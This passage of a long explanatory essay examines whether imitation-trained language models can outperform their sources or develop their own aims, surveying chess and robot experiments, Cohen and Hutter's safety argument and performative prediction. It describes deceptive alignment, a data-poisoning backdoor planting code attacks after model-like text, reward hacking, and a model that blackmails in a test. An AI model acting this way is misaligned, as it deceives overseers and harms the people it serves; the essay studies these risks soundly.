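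The forum commenter and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right, because the commenter was talking about a model's actions and Yudkowsky about what a model must be able to work out. A model that predicts every blunder of a weak chess player may understand the game better than the player, but it will make the same blunders if a program plays the moves it predicts. Karvonen's chess network had some hidden ability of this kind. In games with random openings, that ability showed only when he strengthened the network's internal representation of skill.

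To get better actions than the sources took, someone has to use the predictions differently or change what the model is predicting.

### Cancelling out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that ordinary sampling can't outperform the best source if every source is equally likely to have produced each example. Suppose there are k experts, and R(fᵢ) is the average reward that expert i earns. A model that has learned their combined behaviour perfectly earns

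R(model) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

The model draws each action as though it had picked an expert at random, so its reward is the average of theirs.

A setting called temperature, written τ, changes how the program chooses actions from the model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, it samples from the original probabilities. As τ approaches 0, it almost always takes the most probable action.

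Suppose that in some chess position, players find the one good move 40% of the time and choose each of six bad moves 10% of the time. At temperature τ = 1, the model also plays the good move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5, this rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%, and near zero it is almost 100%. The effect is similar to holding a vote among the players, so it removes mistakes only when they are scattered across different moves. If the other 60% of players all choose the same bad move, the model will play that move nearly every time at low temperature.

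Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict Lichess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500 and leaving out the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as the proof predicts.

To find where the improvement came from, they used the chess program Stockfish to judge the moves of the network trained on the weakest players' games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the higher rating apparently came from avoiding blunders at a few critical moments.

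The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a player rated 1500 from one rated 2000. In line with this, the moves in the 1500 data were less varied. They could measure the variety only in positions that occurred often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

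This experiment contradicts the idea that an imitator can never outperform its sources, because the networks were not rewarded for winning. It also shows how limited this kind of gain can be. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Combining what different people know

The proof assumes that all the experts are equally likely to write about any given topic. In reality, lawyers write more about law, and cryptographers write more about codes. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 50%. A model that samples at τ = 1 scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so it beats both without any change to the temperature.

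Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the condition for two experts, a and b:

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here rₐ(x) is expert a's average reward on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a wrote the text about it, and E averages over the test questions. So, on the whole, experts must write more about the questions they answer better. If confident amateurs write most of the text on a subject, the model will tend to repeat their mistakes.

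Abreu and colleagues tested this with an invented world, so that the models couldn't already know the facts. They simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about fictional people, places and other things, and trained GPT-2 on their writing. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made scattered mistakes about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. In another version, the experts specialised and wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

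The hardest questions required two facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know which town somebody was born in, and another which country that town is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on the single facts and on 80,000 examples of combining two facts from the same field. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations appear together. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

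The last result suggests that this kind of gain depends heavily on written reasoning. Once the model has written the name of the town, it only has to recall what one expert knew about it. So an imitator can give answers that none of its sources could have given, but here somebody had supplied every fact, and the training data contained many examples of how to combine them. Abreu and colleagues don't cover whether an imitator can discover a new skill. Their simulated experts also produce much cleaner data than the internet, where people hold the same misconceptions and write confidently about things they don't understand.

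### A robot that outperforms its operators

In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), robots trained by imitation succeeded at three tasks more often than people who operated the robots remotely without help. The tasks were carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes, standing a marker upright after passing it between two grippers, and pouring wine into a glass. The people succeeded in 0% to 10% of attempts, and the trained robots succeeded in 60% to 70%.

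The training used no reward, but imitation alone doesn't explain the result. A coding agent had written software "guardrails" that corrected the operators' commands, for example by limiting how far the bottle and glass could move apart. After each round, the agent studied recordings of the attempts and revised the guardrails. With the final version, the operators succeeded 70% to 90% of the time, and the robots learned from the corrected commands. The same guardrails also corrected the trained robots' actions. The robots were therefore imitating a person working with the software, and they didn't surpass that combination. The experiment shows that developers can improve an imitator by improving its demonstrations, even when no person can perform the task unaided.

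### Speed and numbers

A model that equals people on each piece of work can still get more done by working faster. Yudkowsky points out that somebody may spend an hour writing a rap battle, while training pushes a model to predict each word as it comes. The published reply notes that people can improvise rap too, but few could improvise a scientific paper or a computer program. Finished text doesn't show most of the drafting that went into it. A model that learns to predict such text well can produce similar work much faster than the person who wrote it.

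Developers can also run many copies of a model on the computers that trained it. Suppose one attempt at a hard problem has a 5% chance of success. If 100 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. One person with the same skill would need a very long time to make 100 attempts.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail for unrelated reasons. If they all lack the same idea, 100 attempts may be no better than one. Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to write a program that passes a test and hard when it is to choose a good policy. More copies also can't speed up the parts of a job that involve waiting for real-world results. A thousand copies could propose vaccines in an afternoon, but a clinical trial would still take months.

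Because of these limits, speed and numbers help most where work divides into separate parts and results are quick to check, as in much programming. There, a large team of fast imitators could do things that no individual could, even if none of the team's ideas were beyond human ability.

### Asking for an expert who never existed

A prompt can describe a document that doesn't exist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of telling a model that a researcher has started a project, then asking for an observation of the outcome a year later. To predict the outcome well, the model has to infer what the researcher would have done during that year. A user could also ask for a paper by someone who has mastered two fields that no living person has mastered together.

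Some experiments support a modest version of this idea. Models answered more truthfully when given the prompt that attributed answers to a careful Professor Smith, so describing an author can produce better answers than an ordinary prompt. But people already knew those answers, and it is easier to get a model to write like its best sources than to get it to write better than any of them.

One obstacle is that a prompt can specify only what a document looks like. The words "here is a brilliant proof" may introduce a brilliant proof, but on the internet they often introduce a bad one. Even if the model predicts that the proof will be correct, it still has to find the proof. Describing a better mathematician doesn't give the model more computing power or knowledge, so if it can't find the proof, it may produce something that only resembles one.

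A request for exceptional work can also change who the model predicts as the author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares asking for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990, the likeliest players would have been exceptional people. By 2022, they would almost certainly have been computers. Suppose computers play 1% of recorded games, and half of their games reach a certain standard, compared with one human game in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a computer played a game of that standard is

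(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98.

In chess this does no harm and may help the model play better. In other subjects, a user who wanted the work of an imaginary human expert may get a prediction of what an AI would write, possibly an AI with bad aims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore limits safe requests to work that some conceivable human society could produce, since an AI is almost the only plausible author of anything beyond that. This limit could still be far above what any one person can do, because a society can have many experts working together for years.

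A model's capability is a separate limit, and asking for more than it can do adds risk without improving the work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests finding this limit by requesting less and less likely achievements, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when the quality no longer improves.

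## Could a model trained only to imitate people come to pursue aims of its own?

Most of the goals described so far had an obvious source, such as a prompt, a reward or the people a model imitates. In the third route on Christiano's list, which needs none of these, learning to predict text could in principle give a pure imitator (a model trained only to match human data) an aim that nobody demonstrated or asked for.

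### Choices inside a predictor

Suppose a model has to predict the last chapter of a long detective novel. It can't give every earlier detail equal attention, so something in the network has to determine which clues to carry forward and how much computation to use on each suspect.

Training could build in fixed habits for this, such as keeping track of anyone the author describes twice. Christiano expects a sufficiently strong predictor to do better by forecasting the results of some of these choices. It would estimate how well it would predict the ending if it concentrated on the alibi or on the will, and pick the better option. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to lower its loss, tends to keep whatever improves prediction, so it would probably keep the part of the network that makes these forecasts. That part would meet Yudkowsky's definition of a consequentialist,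 though it would consider only a tiny range of options and outcomes.

When another forum user asked for a more concrete story, Christiano replied that a full one might have to describe billions of parts working together. He thought people could fill in enough of it to verify that this can happen in principle, but not in a realistic way. The experiments on rhymes and sentences found some planning inside predictors, but the planning was about which words to write rather than what to compute.

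The asker also noticed a gap between the story and its conclusion. A planner that allocates attention inside a network isn't yet trying to change anything outside it. Christiano's only explanation for this step, in his list, is that goal-directed thinking may generalise in unpredictable ways.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that nobody has shown how to cover that distance. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome should show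 that every step towards it is plausible.

One critic, who agrees that imitators are probably safe, objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly could. A defender of the argument replied that most people who received $10 million would invest it rather than take risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this lack of ambition. The critic answered that many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get away with it, and said it would be surprising if the share were below 10%.

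The critic is right about the first half of the argument, which relies on the imitator behaving like a person in situations no person has been in. The training data doesn't determine what a good imitation would be in those situations, and an imitator that works much faster than people, in thousands of copies, could reach them. The second half is stronger, because most people, however powerful, want their family and friends to survive. But it only rules out extinction. People commit fraud and blackmail fairly often, and a faithful imitator of those people would too.

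The argument also assumes that the training data records ordinary human conduct, and Christiano describes how an attacker could make this assumption false. The attacker publishes collections of code in which an expert attack on the code immediately follows a passage that looks like a language model's output. People rarely write such passages, so a model trained on these collections might behave normally until it had generated a long passage of its own, and then continue with an attack. The model would be imitating its data accurately, but its developers wouldn't know that an attacker had planted some of that data.

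### A planner that serves prediction

Cohen and Hutter go on to reject six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous. The closest to Christiano's third route is one they call the attention director, which they trace to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. They restate it in five steps:

1. To imitate people is to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
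3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then use all available resources.
5. The part of the network that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter do not dispute the first three steps. They object that the fourth is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas a prediction is finished almost immediately. Resources that take years to gather would be of little use in predicting the next word.

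Their main objection is to the fifth step. To compare its options, the planner needs a model of their consequences. In the simplest model, its choices affect only the current calculation, until the prediction comes out. In a more complicated one, its choices change the state of a particular computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effect until it produces its output. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the planner to have the simpler model, and so to see no connection between its choices and control over humanity.

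Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated model requires extra information, even though the planner already needs to know a great deal about Earth to predict people, and the computer is part of Earth. A description of Earth includes only the choice the planner actually makes. To weigh its options, the planner also has to know what would follow from choices it doesn't make, so it needs a rule connecting every possible choice to the state of the computer. Facts about the physical world don't include that rule, and nothing in the planner's experience would require it.

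A planner of this kind may know a lot about the outside world. The objection assumes only that it doesn't model its own effects there. This assumption is reasonable while a network trains on fixed text, but weaker once the network runs in an agent loop, where each command changes what it reads next. If developers then train the network on records of its own work, learning how its outputs affect the world would help it do better in training. Even then, the network would be learning about the effects of its commands, and a planner that only directs attention inside the network might still not model its own effects on the world.

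### A plan that nobody carries out

Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that if a system can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, it contains the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter call this the rational subroutine argument and add the step it needs to reach a dangerous conclusion: the part of the system that does this reasoning will find that gaining control over people serves its ends, and so will gain it.

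They accept the first step if it refers to the way people plan, which is fairly well and a bit lazily. They see no reason why predicting people should require unlimited planning, which would use every resource within reach.

They also find a more basic gap in the argument. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money from a bank account. The routine can work out which keys to press, but no computers will be made unless something presses those keys on a machine connected to the email and bank accounts. There is no reason in the argument to think that any part of an imitator would do so. A routine whose possible actions were to write values into the memory of the computer it runs on would be an exception, because producing its plan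 would also carry it out. But predicting what people do doesn't require a routine with those options.

An agent loop does take actions, but they are the ones the model predicts somebody would take next, so it carries out a takeover plan only if the person or character being imitated would. That danger comes from the choice of character, which developers can at least examine. For this reply of Cohen and Hutter's to hold, the results of any planning inside the network must affect the output only as evidence of what a person would do. A network that imitated people rather badly could still meet that condition.

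### A planner that waits

The most worrying possibility is that the network contains a planner that has a goal other than accurate prediction and hides it. Hubinger and colleagues described this in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. Their examples involved reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter first restate the argument to apply to imitators.

Imagine two networks that predict the training data equally well. One works out what a person might do and outputs that. The other contains a planner with a goal of its own, and the planner believes that it

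- is part of a program running on a machine on Earth;
- can affect how training changes its parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, through what it outputs;
- will be able to affect the outside world once training is over.

This planner has a reason to let the network imitate people well throughout training, so that training doesn't change the planner's goal, and then to act on that goal afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues said that training might produce the second kind of network, but they didn't say this was the more likely result.

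Cohen and Hutter doubt that a planner would form those beliefs. People need to think of the world as lasting in order to survive. A planner inside an imitator exists only because it helps with the current prediction, so it doesn't need to believe that anything continues after the current calculation. It also doesn't need a belief about which part of the world is "itself".

The information it would need is available, since much text now explains how developers train and deploy language models. A strong predictor will have learned these facts about language models in general. Cohen and Hutter's point still holds if the planner doesn't apply them to its own choices, which is plausible for a base model. This is less plausible for an assistant, because post-training often teaches a model to describe itself as an AI that a company trained. After post-training, however, a model is usually no longer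 a pure imitator.

They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. To pass as an ordinary imitator, it must rely on another part of the network to predict what a person would do. Its only useful job during training is to approve that prediction, which they point out takes no ability at all. Each update changes a great many parameters at once, in whatever direction improves the prediction, and a planner that must always give the same approval cannot control those changes. Training should gradually replace it with something that always approves, or reuse its parameters for better predictions.

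If the planner shares its parameters with the part that imitates people, Cohen and Hutter expect the same thing to happen more slowly. They compare it to a network that learns to name both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If developers keep training it on pictures alone, it gradually loses its ability to recognise artists.

They admit that this second objection isn't conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. It is also weaker late in training. Once the loss has almost stopped falling, the updates roughly cancel out on average, so a planner that doesn't harm the predictions might last a long time. That would depend on practical details, such as how strongly the training procedure penalises parameters that contribute nothing.

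### Three more arguments

The other arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject take less explaining.

In 2016, Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are sending its data and will insert deliberate errors at well-chosen times to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that if those beings choose to copy a certain kind of world, it is simpler to suppose that the data comes directly from such a world.

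In 2019, David Krueger argued that "achieve this in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a person would", so a model trained to imitate people might learn the first instead of the second. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data contains many human actions that are clearly not the best possible, and that a capable predictor would detect this. Krueger had called a similar reply very good, but he thought that networks might learn in sudden jumps. A network could then be dangerous after it has learned that people plan but before it has learned how limited their planning is.

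Finally, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a model might conclude it was in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story to its end. Cohen and Hutter point out that the story's human author wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so an accurate continuation wouldn't contain a working plan. This reply depends on the model imitating well, because even if it knows more than the author, it must write only what the author would have written.

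### When the imitator keeps learning

Several critics doubt that a very capable system would remain a pure imitator. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, considers a network trained on the record of a game-playing program improving from random play over a million steps. Developers then freeze the network's parameters and have it continue the record. The program improved by repeatedly changing its own parameters, so the frozen network would have to reproduce the effects of those changes without changing its own. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. By the same reasoning, a model might imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but it could not imitate the process by which he might spend years building a new field that the model's training data doesn't contain.

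One commenter objected that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, which lets it learn far more than it could in a single calculation. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more text, which the same frozen network has to make sense of from scratch each time. The commenter thought a clever enough model could write notes that it would quickly understand, and neither persuaded the other.

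Safety may not depend on who is right about notes. If continuing to update the network makes a system more useful, developers have a reason to do it, and the system's behaviour will then depend partly on what the new training rewards. One critic gives the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who were always kind to the ghosts. If the agent then trains for a higher score, it will soon stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter's basic argument would no longer apply, because the agent's training no longer pushes it to resemble those people.

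A supporter of imitation replied that the extra learning could also be imitation. The system would learn new things over months because the people it imitates do, and developers would judge it by how closely it matched them. This would preserve the argument, but it requires a method for imitating people faithfully over very long periods, which the supporter acknowledged doesn't exist yet.

Cohen and Hutter think that reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are much riskier than imitators, and ask regulators to treat the two differently. Most leading models can't be classed simply as imitators. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes current leading language models as reinforcement learners that developers keep close to a purely predictive model by penalising departures from it. It finds that this penalty doesn't reliably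 restrain an advanced agent when the predictive model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

### Forecasts that cause what they forecast

The asker also wondered whether a very powerful language model might learn to take real-world actions to predict the next token better. A model could influence the world without running any commands if people read its forecasts.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

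f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it correct, so that f(p) = p. This happens at 10%, 60% and 90%, but only 10% and 90% are stable. If the newspaper starts slightly below 60% and keeps revising its forecast to match the new risk, the forecast drifts down to 10%, and if it starts slightly above 60%, the forecast drifts up to 90%. The table shows the average log loss for these and some other forecasts.

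| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Average log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest and score equally well, although the bank would probably survive the first and fail after the second. Publishing about 97% gets the best score. This overstates the risk a little, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome becomes easier to predict. A forecaster that chose its forecasts purely to maximise its expected score would therefore help to ruin the bank.

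The log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a dishonest forecast in some situations, even if only one honest forecast exists.

#### Why fixed text doesn't reward steering

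Ordinary next-token training never puts a model in the position of a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run could help cause one. Suppose the training text includes an old article about a bank that survived. The article ends the same way whatever the model predicts. If the model gave a run a 97% chance, it has a loss of about 5 bits where the article reports the bank's survival. No reader saw the forecast, so it could not cause withdrawals, and gradient descent has no successful influence to reinforce.

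A model trained this way could still affect events if somebody published its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it might adjust its forecast to match its beliefs while its beliefs shift to account for the forecast. It could then settle only on a self-fulfilling value. In the bank's case this might be 10% or 90%, depending on accidental details such as where the model started, not on any preference for a more predictable world. The result could be very bad for the bank even though the model wouldn't be pursuing an aim.

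#### How retraining can reward it

But developers may also train a model on events that it has influenced. In Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020), a lender's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the lender charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When data shifts, developers usually retrain the model on the new results. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the data it produces, so further retraining doesn't change it.

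Plain retraining still doesn't reward influence itself. Each round takes the latest results as given and fits the model to them. With retraining after every forecast and plenty of data each time, the newspaper's forecast would end at 10% if it started at 50%, and at 90% if it started at 70%. No step compares these two outcomes or favours either.

Other kinds of training do make that comparison. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that repeated retraining can end with a much higher loss than necessary, and develops methods that minimise the loss while accounting for the model's own influence on the data. This may be a sensible way for a lender to lose less money. In the newspaper's case, the loss is lowest at a forecast of about 97%.

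Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that developers can accidentally reward a program for influencing the data it will see later. They distinguish between having no such incentive, as when the data is fixed, and having one that stays hidden from the program because its training method can't detect the benefit. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero next time, so a worse guess now makes the next round easier to predict.

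Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, so they passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often failed the test. A learner that happened to make the bad guess had easier numbers to predict later, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. Success was still measured by prediction error, and no individual learner planned anything.

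Population-based training had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing people an article increased their interest in its subject. The service predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed its readers' interests faster and further. The extra change in interests appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from influencing people.

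An outer selection process isn't always necessary. In another test, a simple reinforcement learning program was supposed to consider only its immediate reward, but in three of five runs it kept choosing an action whose benefit came one step later. Its current and previous actions were usually the same, so it attributed the previous action's benefits to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that whichever learner came next benefited from a bad guess. This almost eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service.

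Language models increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote or influenced, so they can affect their own future data. By itself this resembles plain retraining, because next-token training only fits the model to the text it is given. Training would reward steering if developers gave a model credit for changes it had caused. For example, a company might publish different models' forecasts to separate groups of readers and keep the model with the best record, or use reinforcement learning to train a single model on the scores of its published forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that both selection between learning methods and reinforcement learning can bring back the incentive to steer. If all the models forecast for the same readers, any steering would benefit them all, so the comparison would favour it much less.

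A model trained only on fixed text has no incentive to make its predictions come true, though a planner inside it could still generalise in a way that training didn't reward. Researchers who study AI oracles have proposed that the model predict only what would happen in a world its answer couldn't influence. A newspaper that uses an AI to forecast whether a bank will fail could approximate this by training it only on forecasts that nobody read until the outcome was known.

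## How much of today's agents' goal pursuit comes from imitation?

Almost every agent in daily use has been trained on reward as well as on text, so an agent's success at booking a train is weak evidence that it learned to pursue goals by imitation. It may have learned mainly from reward. Watching the finished agent can't settle this, but comparing a model before and after each stage of its training gives better evidence.

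### What each stage rewards

Pre-training scores a model on predicting ordinary text, whether the people in it act well or badly. Developers then usually train the model on recorded agent runs, using the same log loss as in pre-training. A command scores well at this stage if it matches the record, though developers often keep only runs that succeeded. In the last stage, the model attempts tasks itself, and a program or a grader scores the results. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint that comes with a marking scheme. The model's early slides are poor but improve as training favours whatever scored well.

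Most methods for this last stage build on the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ)].

Here J is the average reward, ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters θ, R is the reward for one run, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same task. The sum is the adjustment that next-token training would make if that run were a demonstration. So the model is trained to imitate its own runs when they beat the baseline, and runs that score below it become less likely.

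Suppose a model attempts the `price.py` repair eight times and the test passes twice. The baseline is 1/4, so each successful run gets a weight of 3/4 and each failure gets −1/4. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that produced random tokens would almost never repair the program, so the first successes to reinforce come from what the model learned by imitation.

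The later stages also overlap. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, explains that the previous version learned agent tasks partly through repeated self-distillation, or training on its own outputs. The newer version uses reinforcement learning on long interactions.

Many of the runs that a model imitates now come from other models, and it can pick up those models' traits too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received supervised post-training but no reinforcement learning. It would already blackmail someone in the test with the fictional executive. They traced this largely to the "teacher" model that had written the training examples. The behaviour disappeared when a different teacher wrote the replies to a small set of prompts, but not when those prompts were deleted.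 Gemini had learned to blackmail by imitation, though the teacher may have picked it up through reward.

### Does reward select a goal or create one?

On Christiano's list, reinforcement learning may strengthen something the model can already do or create goal pursuit from scratch. The commenter in *how would a language model become goal directed* who favoured Decision Transformers leaned towards the second, arguing that training towards a single high reward makes it easier for the network to be the agent than to simulate one, so the network acquires preferences of its own.

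Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the selection effect with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let T be the average of s over the model's outputs. If an update multiplies each output's probability by a factor ω, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

A trait becomes more common if the outputs that show it tend to gain probability. If no output shows the trait, it can't spread. But a trait that earns no reward itself can still spread if it tends to accompany something that is rewarded.

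One experiment tested this by training a small model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Deferring had been an easy way for a weak model to earn the reward during training.

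This fits the first reading, since the model could already follow suggestions and reward made it do so more often. But the equation can't rule out the second reading, because it holds for any update, however unlikely the trait was beforehand. If a behaviour starts with a one-in-a-million probability and each update doubles its odds, it appears about half the time after 20 updates. Natural selection also only changes how common existing variants are, and over many generations it has produced eyes. The two readings therefore differ mainly in how improbable the rewarded behaviour was in the original model.

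Some evidence counts against the narrower claim that reward merely selects a character. If it did, we might expect a model that learned to cheat on its tasks to adopt a malicious persona, as the models trained on insecure code did. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a model trained with reinforcement learning took misaligned actions but never adopted such a persona, and it did not misbehave in a selection of tests that had previously exposed malicious personas. A defender of the persona selection model could reply that the reward had selected a harmless character who treats the task as a game, but the result does not require that explanation.

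Christiano now puts much more weight on reward than he did in 2022. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### Giving the base model more attempts

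One way to find out what reward training adds is to give the base model many attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, and the reward-trained version solves it 60% of the time. The reward-trained model is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so it could already solve the problem before reward training.

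Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), using tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Training with reward had made some solutions more frequent and others too rare to find. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

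Longer training can give a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model with reward for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed to solve in any number of attempts. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the experiment shows what long reward training can add to imitation rather than what it can do alone.

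Neither experiment tested agents on long tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a model that had to follow written directions through city streets. The model was trained to turn by naming compass directions, then tested on saying "left" or "right" instead. It began with 80.8% of steps correct on this test. Further training with reward raised the figure to 91.8%, while further imitation of correct runs lowered it to 1.3%. The model trained by further imitation had probably learned the form of the commands along with the route-finding. More varied demonstrations might have prevented this, so the result doesn't show that imitation always produces this rigidity.

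Comparisons that allow many attempts also set a low standard for having an ability. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from errors, it will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. It has the skill in some sense, but that doesn't help a customer who wants one train ticket. Training with reward can make a system much more goal-directed, by MacDermott and Fox's measure, without teaching it any new action. If there are four trains to choose from, a system that picks the right one 30% of the time and picks evenly among the others the rest of the time scores 0.01 bits for the goal of reaching the destination. A system that picks the right one 97% of the time scores 1.76 bits.

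Reward also accounts for much recent commercial progress. ChinaTalk attributes all the gains between successive models of one generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to post-training, because those models share a base model. But reward depends on imitation, since a model that hadn't learned to imitate would rarely do anything worth rewarding. A model trained only to imitate, in turn, would often fail to do things it is capable of. Because each contribution depends on the other, we can't assign a percentage of an agent's goal pursuit to each.

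### Acting better, predicting worse

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that assistants built from Llama 2 and OLMo base models predicted text worse than the base models did. This held across nine collections of text, including conversations with an assistant. Giving both kinds of model further next-token training on each collection did not close the gap. This suggests that reward does more than help a model use what it had learned from text, because otherwise the model might be expected to predict text as well as before.

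The assistants were much better than base models at predicting their own output. While writing, an assistant gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. The researchers had the models continue each of 80 short prompts 100 times. For an average prompt, the same ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of an assistant's replies. These repeated passages tended to come in the same order, with more varied text between them.

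Li and colleagues suggest that the loss and the gain have the same cause. An agent working towards a distant result needs to know roughly what it will do later, so it benefits from making its own behaviour predictable. A model that predicts other people's text has to stay uncertain wherever they might write different things. More predictable behaviour would also reduce predictor-policy incoherence, since an agent that reliably finishes what it starts can plan on doing so.

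They think the trade-off may be unavoidable. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues instead that common kinds of fine-tuning do avoidable damage to a model's predictions. The experiments cover too few methods to show which view is right. The assistants had also been through supervised training before any training on people's preferences, so reward may not have caused the whole loss.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be safe

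Developers often limit how far reward can move a model by penalising departures from the version they started with. The hope is that if the original imitates decent people, a model that stays close to it will behave decently too. The usual penalty is the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(x) log (π(x) / β(x)),

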